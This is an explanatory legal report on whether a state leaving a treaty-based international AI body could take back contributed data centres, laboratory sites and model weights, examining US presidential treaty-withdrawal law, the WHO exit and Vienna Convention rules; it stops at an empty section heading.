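# Taking back AI assets given to an international body: what the law allows a state that withdraws

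## What would it mean to take back a contributed lab, model or data centre?

An international body is an organization that states create by treaty, with its own legal existence and property. Examples are the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Several researchers and policy groups want governments to found such a body for artificial intelligence. Member states would pool what advanced AI needs: laboratories, data centres full of specialized chips, and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

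A new government may think its predecessor gave away too much. Whether it could take an asset back would depend on the body's charter (the treaty that creates the body and sets its rules) and on any contribution agreement (a separate contract or treaty under which a state hands over a particular asset). It would also depend on physical facts, such as which country the machines are in.

### Who owns what a state hands over

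The law treats an international body as a person separate from its members, able to own things, sign contracts, take on debts and go to court, a status lawyers call legal personality. The International Court of Justice recognized it for the United Nations in 1949, when the UN wanted to claim compensation for the killing of its mediator in Palestine. National law then gives this status effect within a country. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets bodies that the President has designated make contracts, buy and sell land and goods, and sue.

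Some international bodies exist largely to own something. The United States and its allies set up INTELSAT, which built the first global satellite telephone and television network, to own and manage that system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Where a body does own its assets, membership alone gives a state no claim to particular ones. For example, a state with a 52% share in a body doesn't thereby own 52 of every 100 chips in the body's data centres.

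One party can also hold title to an asset (legal ownership) while another has custody of it (physical or technical control). In August 2026, for example, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European states buy supercomputers together, signed a contract for a machine named LUMI-AI. It will be housed in Kajaani, in the data centre of CSC, Finland's national computing centre, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer*. Six countries are paying for it alongside EuroHPC, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The buyer is therefore a joint body, the custodian is a national centre, and the host state (the state on whose territory an asset of the body stands) is Finland. If a funder other than Finland withdrew, it would be arguing over a machine in another country.

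What a state can take back also depends on the form of its contribution. If the state pays cash and the body buys chips with it, the state never owned the chips, so the body can return only money. An in-kind contribution, meaning goods, sites or services, is different because it had an owner before the body received it. The state may have given it outright, transferring both title and custody, or leased it, transferring only custody. With model weights, the state may have given the body a licensed copy and kept using its own.

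### Leaving, recovering and being paid

A government that regrets a contribution may be after any of three results, and it can get one without the others.

The state may only want to end its own membership by withdrawing. Withdrawal normally ends its vote and, after any notice period, its duty to keep paying, but does not by itself transfer any property. A state that gave a data centre outright in the first year and withdraws in the third does not regain it by leaving.

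A withdrawing state may want the asset itself, such as particular racks or a building, or the deletion of a particular copy of a model's weights. For this it needs title or a reversion term, a clause that returns an asset (or gives a right to demand it) when a stated event such as withdrawal occurs. A lease also works, since the building comes back when the lease ends, whether or not the state is still a member. A host state could also seize the machines, because they are already inside its borders, but that would raise the question of what it then owes everyone else.

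The withdrawing state may instead accept money. A settlement of accounts is the calculation of what a departing member and the body owe each other, and the state may end up receiving money or owing it. For AI assets, receiving the machines' price could be very different from getting the machines back. A government that leaves because it wants its own frontier programme needs chips straight away, and if supply is tight, it would have to wait for the chips it buys with a refund.

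### What governments and researchers have proposed

No international body yet develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The closest to one is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026 as a non-profit research lab, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It starts with more than €1 billion, of which private founding partners have promised €800 million over five years. The lab still lacks its planned legal form, an EU consortium known as an EDIC, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. It is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

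The EFAI states' planned contribution would be easy to take back. They intend to provide access to public computers, up to 100 million GPU hours a year for five years (a GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models). That is the work of about 11,400 chips running day and night. The chips would stay where they are, and a state that left would stop supplying hours.

The philosopher William MacAskill sketches a body called "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, and appends a treaty in plain English. The research organization Forethought published the paper in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the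 chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its approval. MacAskill offers all this tentatively, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and says this line of research will not continue.

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from training frontier models of their own, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries and to companies. Shareholders would receive a share of the profits, and countries would also get votes, but equity would not include ownership of any particular machine.

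The United States would also contribute more than 52% of the money. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, so until outsiders buy in, it would provide 52 of every 67 dollars, or about 78%. If outsiders bought every share on offer at the same price, and the countries in good standing got their 10% for free, as the draft seems to intend, the American share would still be 52 of every 90 dollars, or about 58%. An American government asking for its contribution back would presumably start from one of those figures rather than 52%.

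Under the draft, the body would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Half of its computing hardware would be on US territory and half on the territory of other founders, but the treaty text does not specify who would own it. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same piece, suggests a variant in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips. That would make a great difference to a state that wanted to leave, though MacAskill raises it as a gentler alternative to remote kill switches on the data centres.

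Neither the treaty text nor the footnotes contain a withdrawal clause, though this may mean little, since the draft is only a sketch. Still, MacAskill did consider that the United States might turn on its partners. To stop it from taking over the data centres once AGI exists, the draft includes kill switches and a scheme to split the encrypted weights among the founders, but it has no provision for a formal US withdrawal.

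A later US government that wanted to vote itself a way out could pass ordinary decisions with its 52%, since they need only a simple majority. Amending the treaty is a major decision and needs two-thirds, as does passing the body's intellectual property to a private company. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need all eight other founders, whose 15% would bring the total to 67%, to reach two-thirds without outside help. In practice the bar might be a little lower, because shares held by companies carry no votes. According to MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founding members would also have to consent. A government could instead wait for the treaty to end, but that could take longer than a four-year term. MacAskill calls the treaty an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

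A state that managed to withdraw would be subject to the draft's rules for non-members. Under those rules, a country that trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) without the body's permission loses its good standing, and the members cut it off from AI-related trade. If the United States left to build its own frontier models, it would therefore lose AI-related trade with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill put on the founders' list because nobody can make advanced chips without them. It might recover its old hardware but then struggle to replace it.

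*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a different design. A publicly controlled institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI would start with EU and European Economic Area states as members, plus partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The institution would have a central facility for sensitive work, plus computing hubs in several countries, and host countries might pay for their own hubs.

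Despite the name, the think tank favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, over a treaty organization like CERN. It chose this model after asking The Good Lobby, a civic organization, to compare six. The main reason is speed. Treaty organizations take years to set up, whereas EuroHPC, itself a Joint Undertaking, was running ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also take money from companies as well as states, and admit countries outside the EU. It has legal personality and can own property, but it is based on an EU regulation rather than its own treaty, so EU law would set the rules for leaving.

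The blueprint covers suspending and expelling members who misbehave. Its only mention of voluntary withdrawal is a passing remark that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding and are in theory free to withdraw afterwards. It does not address what a withdrawing member would take with it.

### A worked example

Suppose states set up a body roughly like the one Forethought proposes. Its members contribute $10 billion of computing hardware, half of it located in the United States, which supplied 52% of the total. The United States also leases the body a laboratory site and hands over a copy of a model's weights. The leased site is closer to the European blueprint, since MacAskill's body would hire existing AI companies to do the development. Three years later, a new American government withdraws from the body.

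Ten billion dollars is a plausible figure. The EU's call for AI "gigafactories" in July 2026 envisaged up to seven sites for €30 billion, a little over €4 billion each, though governments had committed only about €1 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The example's hardware would fill about two of those sites.

| Asset | Who holds title | Who has custody |
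|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the United States, $5 billion | Open: the body, or the members in shares | The body, on US soil |
| Hardware in other member states, $5 billion | Open: the body, or the members in shares | The body, on foreign soil |
| Laboratory site | The United States | The body, as tenant |
| Copy of the model's weights | Depends on the contribution agreement | The body; the United States keeps its own copy |
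| Models the body has trained since | The body | The body |

If the members pooled their money, the United States paid for 52% of every rack, wherever it stands. Other members would then have paid $2.4 billion towards the $5 billion of hardware on American soil, and the United States $2.6 billion towards machines abroad. A new government might still be tempted to keep the American half and treat the matter as settled, since the United States paid $5.2 billion in total, close to the price of the hardware it has at home. These figures are purchase prices, which overstate what the hardware is worth now, because the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years and three of those have passed.

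## Can a President withdraw the United States without Congress?

In the worked example, a new American government withdraws from the AI body three years after its predecessor joined. Withdrawing could take only a letter from the Secretary of State to the depositary, the government or official that keeps a treaty's records. The Constitution has no rule on whether the President needs Congress's agreement first. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority, and no court has stopped them.

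Under Article II, the President makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and Article VI makes those treaties part of the supreme law of the land. Neither article covers how a treaty ends. According to *Leaving the Twilight Zone*, an essay by the lawyer Cormac Broeg on how Congress could protect a treaty, the question did not come up in the debates at the Constitutional Convention or the state ratifying conventions either.

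Presidents have gradually come to end treaties without Congress. Congress ended the first treaties itself. In July 1798, when war with France seemed likely, it passed an act declaring the French treaties no longer binding, and President Adams signed it. Nineteenth-century presidents who ended treaties usually had permission from Congress or the Senate, or got approval afterwards. In 1927 Calvin Coolidge became the first to end a whole treaty alone, when he took the United States out of a smuggling convention with Mexico. Ending treaties this way became common after the Second World War.

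American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, to mean an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved, often called an Article II treaty. The President can also join an agreement with the approval of a simple majority in both houses (a congressional-executive agreement) or on presidential authority alone (a sole executive agreement). Other countries regard all three as treaties, and the charter of an AI body could take any of these forms.

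### The Taiwan treaty in three courts

In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter decided to recognize the government in Beijing as the government of China, which meant ending recognition of the one in Taiwan. The United States had a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, signed in 1954, which either side could end on one year's notice. Carter's administration gave notice on 23 December 1978 that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980, and did not ask Congress to approve the decision. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of both houses sued.

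A federal district judge in Washington, Oliver Gasch, at first dismissed the suit. He ruled on 6 June 1979 that the members of Congress had not shown that Carter had injured them, because the Senate might still settle the matter by voting. Within hours the Senate voted 59 to 35 for wording that would require its approval to end any mutual defence treaty. This was not a final vote on the resolution, but it was enough to change Gasch's mind.

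In October, Gasch (1979) ruled for the members of Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter*. The treaty let either "party" end it, and Gasch read "party" to mean the United States, not the President alone. He accepted that a President may decide that a treaty should end, and that only the President can give notice to the other country. But he held that ending a treaty also repeals part of the law of the land, which a President cannot do alone. He also reasoned that since a President needs the Senate to change a treaty's terms, the larger power to cancel it cannot belong to the President alone. Carter's notice therefore needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and Gasch barred the Secretary of State from acting on it until then. He limited the ruling to circumstances like these, involving a significant defence treaty with an ally that had kept to its terms.

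The D.C. Circuit, with all its judges sitting, reversed this ruling within weeks in *Senator Barry Goldwater et al. v. James Earl Carter* (1979). It put most weight on the notice clause. The Senate had approved the treaty with that clause in it, had not reserved a role for itself in using it, and had not taken a final vote on Carter's notice. The majority held that the President could act alone in "these precise circumstances". The judges expressly left open whether the Senate could reserve such a role when it first approves a treaty, a question that matters to anyone drafting the American side of an AI charter.

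The majority also rejected the argument that the Senate must help to end treaties because it helps to make them. The same clause of the Constitution requires Senate consent for senior appointments, yet presidents can dismiss many of those officials without it.

Judge George MacKinnon made the fullest judicial case for Congress in his dissent in *Senator Barry Goldwater v. James Earl Carter, President of the United States*. He reasoned that because the Constitution does not expressly give anyone the power to end treaties, the power belongs to the government as a whole, and the Necessary and Proper Clause leaves it to Congress to pass the laws that put such powers into effect. He also argued that a treaty is a law and so, like other laws, is ended by an act of Congress that the President signs. Thomas Jefferson had written much the same in the manual of procedure he compiled as Vice President.

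The two sides disagreed about the history. Carter's lawyers counted 26 terminations, 13 of them without Congress. Goldwater's side listed at least 52 treaties or treaty provisions that had ended with legislative authority. MacKinnon reviewed the administration's 13 and found that Congress had supplied the basis for five, either by direct authorization or by passing a conflicting law. In another four, the other country had already broken off the treaty.

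On 13 December 1979, nineteen days before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment without hearing argument and ordered the district court to dismiss the case. Six of the nine justices backed this outcome, but no five agreed on a reason.

William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, Potter Stewart and John Paul Stevens, thought the dispute was a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He reasoned that the Constitution sets out the Senate's part in making treaties but has no provision on ending them, that different treaties might call for different procedures, and that Congress has its own means of opposing a President. He contrasted the dispute with the steel seizure case of 1952, in which private companies had sued over an act of "profound and demonstrable domestic impact". As far as he could tell,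 ending the Taiwan treaty had effects only abroad.

Lewis Powell also voted for dismissal, but because he thought the case had come too early. A few members of Congress had complained, but neither house had rejected Carter's claim. Powell thought courts should wait until the two branches reached a "constitutional impasse", when the Court would have a duty to decide. He objected that, on Rehnquist's reasoning, it would be a political question even if a President declared a defence treaty in force after the Senate had voted it down, although the Constitution plainly answers that question. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons.

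William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on a narrow ground. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognize foreign governments, and that the defence treaty rested on the abandoned view that Taiwan's government was the government of China. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument before deciding anything.

So no majority ruled on whether Carter had the power, and because the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment, that decision in Carter's favour doesn't bind later courts either. The case also didn't involve a treaty that Congress had protected by statute, a treaty without a withdrawal clause, or an agreement approved by simple majorities. The agreement creating an AI body might well be one of these. Brennan's reasoning would be little help to a President leaving such a body, since withdrawing from pooled research does not normally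 involve recognizing a government.

### Presidents and Congress since 1979

The next serious challenge came when President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal district court in Washington dismissed the case in *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002). The judge held that individual members had no standing, because they had not suffered the personal injury needed to sue, and that the dispute was a political question in any event. The judge found Rehnquist's opinion persuasive but acknowledged, as Broeg points out, that no single rationale from 1979 was controlling.

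Under section 313 of the American Law Institute's 2018 *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the President may withdraw the United States from a treaty "according to established practice". The Institute is a private association of judges, lawyers and academics. Its Restatements summarize the law, and courts often consult them but don't have to follow them. Section 313 bases the President's authority on practice because the Supreme Court has never settled the constitutional question. It covers only withdrawals that the treaty's own terms allow or that international law otherwise justifies. MacAskill's draft charter for an AI body has no withdrawal clause, so a President relying on section 313 to leave the body would need a justification from international law.

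The executive branch has gone further than the Restatement. The Treaty on Open Skies lets members fly unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory and leave on six months' notice. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required the Secretaries of State and Defense to notify its committees at least 120 days before the United States gave that notice. In May 2020 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was leaving and gave the other members notice immediately. Two House committee chairmen, Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, called this a direct violation of the act, according to the American Society of International Law.

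The Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defended the decision. The opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as authoritative. The office reasoned that the President has a constitutional duty to carry out treaties, and that using a withdrawal clause is one way to do so because the treaty itself grants the right to leave. It also reasoned that withdrawal is a message to foreign governments, and only the President speaks to them for the United States. It concluded that the power to use a withdrawal clause belongs exclusively to the President and that Congress could not even delay its use. The 120-day notice Congress required would have lengthened the exit from six months to ten.

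To conclude that Congress may not interfere when the President withdraws from a treaty, the office relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on official documents, contrary to State Department policy. The Court struck it down because only the President may recognize foreign governments. The office argued that leaving a treaty, like recognition, is a matter on which the country must speak with one voice. But the Court derived the recognition power from the President's constitutional power to receive ambassadors, while the office had to derive a withdrawal power from more general provisions.

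The office conceded that Congress can legislate on war, foreign commerce, immigration and foreign aid in ways that affect treaties, and that it can change a treaty's effect inside the United States. It objected to the Open Skies provision because the provision regulated only the President's communication with other governments. A statute about who may use an American data centre would be much harder to attack on that ground.

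In December 2023 Congress passed a broader restriction, on withdrawal from NATO. Section 1250A of that year's defence act bars the President from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and bars the use of federal money to support a withdrawal. The wording closely follows a resolution that eight senators from both parties introduced in January 2019, three days after the *New York Times* reported that Trump had discussed leaving. If a President sent NATO a notice anyway, the confrontation would be much like the kind Powell said a court should decide.

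### Should leaving need the same votes as joining?

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defends a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement should require about as much participation by Congress as joining it did, unless there are exceptional circumstances. The President could withdraw alone from an agreement made without Congress, but would need the approval of both houses to leave one that both houses had approved.

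This rule would suit a body that holds strategic assets, because a President could not alone reverse a two-thirds vote and try to take back the chips and model weights the country had handed over. But if leaving always required the same two-thirds vote, a mistaken commitment would be hard to undo. If all 100 senators voted, 34 of them could keep the United States in an AI body against the wishes of the President, the House and most of the Senate. Gasch's version avoids this by also allowing withdrawal with a majority of both houses. A century of presidents withdrawing from treaties on their own, which the Restatement relied on as evidence, also counts against the principle.

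Broeg defends a more limited power for Congress. Broeg sets aside whether a President may withdraw when Congress has said nothing, and asks what happens when both houses have passed a law protecting a particular treaty. The argument starts from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, which sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. Presidents are strongest when Congress has authorized what they do, and when it is silent they act in a "zone of twilight". They are weakest when they defy Congress, because they can then rely only on their own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter. A law protecting a treaty would move withdrawal from the zone of twilight to this weakest category.

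Broeg then argues that courts could hear the case. The statute would supply the impasse that was missing in 1979, and a court would decide who has the power to leave without judging whether leaving was wise. *Zivotofsky* supports this because the justices did decide a dispute between Congress and the President over foreign affairs, although the Justice Department relies on the case for the opposite conclusion. The hardest objection is that courts sometimes have to stand by a political decision already made, because reversing it would cause confusion abroad. Broeg replies that a notice period removes much of the difficulty. The United States would indisputably remain a member of NATO for a year after giving notice, and a court could rule in that time.

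Broeg rejects the two usual analogies for deciding whether Congress should win such a case. Treaties are not like appointments, which the President can often undo alone, and not quite like statutes. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 75 that the treaty power belongs properly to neither the legislature nor the executive. The founders worried that a single leader could be corrupted and wanted the new republic to be a dependable partner, so Broeg thinks it unlikely that they would have let one person end any treaty against the will of Congress.

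The essay's argument about getting into court is stronger than its historical argument. The historical argument relies on inference because, as Broeg acknowledges, neither Hamilton nor John Jay directly addressed how a ratification might be undone. It would also have to persuade judges despite several decades in which Congress mostly let presidents withdraw.

### Leaving the WHO

The closest recent test is the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization, because Congress had attached conditions to withdrawal before the United States joined. The WHO's drafters deliberately left a withdrawal clause out of its constitution. In a joint resolution of 14 June 1948 approving membership, Congress reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations in full "for the organization's current fiscal year". The WHO accepted this condition,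 and no other member has one like it.

In July 2020, the Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, but Joe Biden took office before the year was up and cancelled it. Trump signed a new order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the depositary's formal notice to the other members, dated the withdrawal notification 22 January 2025 and gave 22 January 2026 as the day it would take effect under the 1948 resolution.

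The administration kept to the notice period but did not pay what the United States owed the WHO. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the WHO put the debt at $260.6 million, half for 2024, which the Biden administration had left unpaid, and half for 2025. Just Security, a law and policy website, gave a lower figure of at least $133 million. According to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a State Department official denied that the statute makes payment a condition of leaving.

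The words "provided, however" make that reading difficult, but the resolution leaves some room for argument. It sets no date for payment and mentions only the current fiscal year, so it may not cover the older arrears. SaharaReporters (2026) quotes Lawrence Gostin, who directs a global health law institute at Georgetown University, as calling the withdrawal "a clear violation of U.S. law" but adding that Trump was "highly likely to get away with it".

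The dispute briefly extended to the US flag outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva, which staff took down on 22 January. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr then said the WHO was refusing to hand it over because it had not approved the withdrawal and the United States owed it money. A day later the State Department announced that it had secured the flag's return and that US Marines in Geneva were holding it, according to Health Policy Watch's *A Flag Recaptured*. An AI body could raise the same two objections to returning a rack of chips in another member's data centre, which would be worth far more than a flag and harder to collect.

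The WHO and the Trump administration have treated the withdrawal differently. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported to the members that they did not have to treat the departure as legally effective while the United States still owed dues. In May 2026 they agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million was still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. This suggests that they still regarded the United States as a member. The WHO has tended to regard states that walked out as inactive members, as Bosi explains in *Can the US Leave the WHO*. The Trump administration had already announced an end to American funding and staffing.

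Much of this argument has taken place in the WHO's governing bodies. Members of Congress who took it to an American court would face the obstacles that defeated Kucinich. Unlike Goldwater, they could point to a condition that both houses had written into law, but they would still have to show an injury of their own. Congress as a whole might be able to show one if it sued, but individual members probably could not.

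On 7 January 2026, the same month the United States left the WHO, President Trump signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them linked to the United Nations. Some are UN offices and programmes with no separate treaty to leave, so withdrawal means ending American participation and funding. Others are treaties, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992 with a clause allowing withdrawal by notice. The clause's text reserves no role for Congress, so the President's position on that convention is much like Carter's.

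### How the form of the agreement changes the answer

If the United States joined an AI body by Article II treaty, and the charter had a withdrawal clause, a President could in practice withdraw without Congress. Presidential practice since Coolidge supports this, as do the Restatement and the Justice Department, and a court would most likely dismiss a lawsuit by members of Congress.

The Senate could try to change this at the start by approving the charter only on condition that withdrawal also needs its consent. The D.C. Circuit left this point undecided. The idea dates back to at least November 1979, when the Justice Department wrote about a proposed condition of this kind for SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. The executive branch would probably object on the grounds it gave in 2020. But the condition would be part of the Senate's original consent, whereas Congress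 imposed the Open Skies restriction some 26 years after the Senate approved that treaty.

The executive branch holds that the President can also withdraw alone from a congressional-executive agreement, although Congress seems to have a stronger claim there because both houses voted for the agreement and it often comes with a statute. The Justice Department's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) advised that the President could take the United States out of NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, without further legislation. Congress had authorized the President to carry out the agreement and, in the department's words, "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw" (quoted in Klehm, 2020, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*). The law professor Curtis Bradley's *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*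 (2018) argues that anyone who accepts that presidents can end Article II treaties alone has no persuasive reason to treat these agreements differently.

Under both arguments, Congress could still limit a President's power to withdraw. If its silence about withdrawal in the NAFTA legislation helped the President, then a limit written into the law that approves an AI charter should weaken a President's case. The limit in the 1948 WHO resolution did not stop Trump, but it required only notice and payment. A law could instead require a vote of both houses before any notice goes out, as section 1250A does for NATO.

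A sole executive agreement is the weakest basis for a lasting commitment, since a later President can end it with no more formality than the earlier one used to make it. It is also an unlikely basis for the body in the worked example, because the United States would be paying $5.2 billion towards the hardware and a President needs Congress to appropriate money on that scale.

Congress would have the most control through that appropriation and any other statute behind the body, because a President can't repeal an act of Congress. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, found it unclear whether the President had the power to leave NAFTA, but concluded that ending the American law that implemented the agreement appeared to need Congress (Triplett, 2019, *Report Questions Trump's Authority to Withdraw U.S. from NAFTA*).

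Suppose Congress had passed one law leasing the laboratory site to the AI body for twenty years and another protecting its data centres from interference. A notice of withdrawal from the President might end American membership a year later, but both laws would remain in force unless Congress had tied them to membership. The President would then need either a repeal or a separate domestic power to seize property.

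A company might also succeed in court where members of Congress fail. If American firms had bought shares in the body or supplied it under contract, as MacAskill's plan would allow, a withdrawal could cost them money inside the United States. They could then claim an injury of their own, and Rehnquist's observation that the Taiwan decision had effects only abroad would not apply to their case. It is uncertain whether a judge would rule on the withdrawal itself or only on compensation.

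A President who gives notice in the first month of a term can easily complete a one-year notice period, but a successor may cancel a notice given in the last year, as Biden did with the notice to the WHO. Broeg suggests that if a President left in defiance of a protective statute and no court would hear the case, the next President could declare that the withdrawal had never been valid and that the treaty was still in force. The other members would then have to decide whether the United States still had a vote and what to do about any machines it had already taken back.

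## What do the law of treaties and existing charters give a member that leaves?

A state that leaves an international body normally recovers only what the charter or a contribution agreement entitles it to. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal ends the state's future duties but doesn't undo what the state has already done. Apart from the IAEA's Statute, which has its own rules for nuclear material, the charters of comparable bodies either let the body keep everything or provide for a payment to the departing member.

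### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

The default rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs treaties between states. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so the rules bind it only where they match custom, the practice that states follow because they accept it as law. A parallel convention of 1986 covers agreements between states and international bodies, which would include most contribution agreements. It has never entered into force, but Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, notes that lawyers widely regard its first 72 articles as custom and that its rules on leaving are practically the same as those of the 1969 convention.

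Under article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer explains that a withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. A breach would put it in a poor position to ask for its chips back, because the other members would already have a legal complaint against it.

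Article 56 covers treaties with no withdrawal clause, such as MacAskill's draft. A state may leave one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice.

This wording was a compromise within the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafted the convention. In 1957 its rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, proposed presuming that such treaties last indefinitely, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, listed treaties that a state could leave, including agreements on scientific and technical cooperation and the charters of international organizations. He also listed those that would continue indefinitely, including peace and disarmament treaties.

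The commission adopted neither proposal. Its 1966 draft allowed withdrawal only where the parties had intended it. Some members wanted to infer a right to leave from the type of treaty alone, but the majority refused. The conference that finished the convention then added the treaty's nature as a second ground.

An AI body like MacAskill's could go on either of Waldock's lists. It would be an international research organization, but its members would also promise not to train very large models outside it without approval, which is closer to arms control. A government that wanted to leave would emphasize the research, while the remaining members would point to the promise. The draft's temporary character might help the departing state. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee decided that it could not, partly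 because the covenant lacked the temporary character of treaties that states may leave. But a charter that runs until a stated date can also suggest that the founders meant to stay until then.

Several states have left organizations whose charters had no exit clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states left the WHO in the same period, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. Helfer writes that they soon came back, accepted that they had only stopped taking part for a while, and paid some of the dues for the years they had missed. An international body might therefore treat a departing state as a member that owes dues, even if the state expected to negotiate over assets as a former member.

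### What withdrawal leaves in place

Article 70 sets out what happens when a treaty ends, and its second paragraph applies the same rules when a single state withdraws from a treaty with many parties. From the day the withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty. But withdrawal "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before that day. Waibel (2018), in *Brexit and Acquired Rights*, notes that this rule is widely regarded as customary law, so it would also apply to the United States.

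Suppose a charter obliges each founder to hand over title to a batch of chips every year, and a founder withdraws after three years. It doesn't have to deliver a fourth batch, but the first three still belong to the body. If the founder had promised the third batch and never sent it, it would still owe that batch. The rule also protects the departing state, which keeps title to a site it has only leased to the body.

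In its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the International Law Commission acknowledged that lawyers disagreed about why completed acts keep their legal force after the treaty behind them has ended, but decided it could state the rule without settling the point. Article 70 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, so founders can write a right to recover assets into a charter, and members can also negotiate one when a state is about to leave.

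The rule protects the rights of "the parties", which leaves out the international body itself, because it is not a party to its own charter. Waibel considered this problem for the European Union, which is not a party to the EU treaties. He argued that the member states had taken on obligations towards the Union and had meant to give it the matching rights, so the obligations survive a withdrawal. The same reasoning would protect an AI body waiting for a promised payment. For racks already delivered, the body could also rely on the transfer itself, which would normally be valid under the property law of the place where the racks stand.

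A committee of the British House of Lords took a different view of article 70 in March 2017, concluding that the EU treaty's withdrawal clause replaced the general rule altogether. On that view, Britain could leave without paying its outstanding share of the EU budget unless it agreed to pay. Waibel considers this a mistake because the EU clause deals with procedure, such as notice and timing, and leaves the rest of the general law in force. His earlier blog post, *The Brexit Bill and the Law of Treaties* (2017), adds that custom is presumed to still govern any point a treaty does not address.

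On Waibel's view, article 70 would still apply to an AI charter that provided only that "any member may withdraw on one year's notice", and the body would keep what it had received. The committee's view would not help a departing state much either because, as Waibel points out, if withdrawal ended Britain's obligations to the Union, it would also end Britain's rights against the Union. A government that used this argument to escape unpaid dues would give up the basis for any claim of its own.

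The convention's rule for restoring the earlier position applies only to treaties that were never valid. Under article 69, each party to a void treaty may require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without it. The grounds for invalidity include fraud, corruption and coercion. A party responsible for the fraud or coercion can't use the rule.

A new government might therefore do better to argue that its predecessor never validly joined than to withdraw. Under article 46, a state can void its consent only if giving it manifestly breached a rule of fundamental importance in the state's own law on who may conclude treaties. Suppose a President had joined the body by sole executive agreement, and a successor claimed that the Constitution required a vote in Congress. American presidents make agreements on their own authority so often that the other members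 could reasonably say any breach was not manifest. Three years of paying dues and attending meetings would also count against the claim, because under article 45 a state can lose the right to contest a treaty by acting as though it were valid.

### Breach, changed circumstances and unjust enrichment

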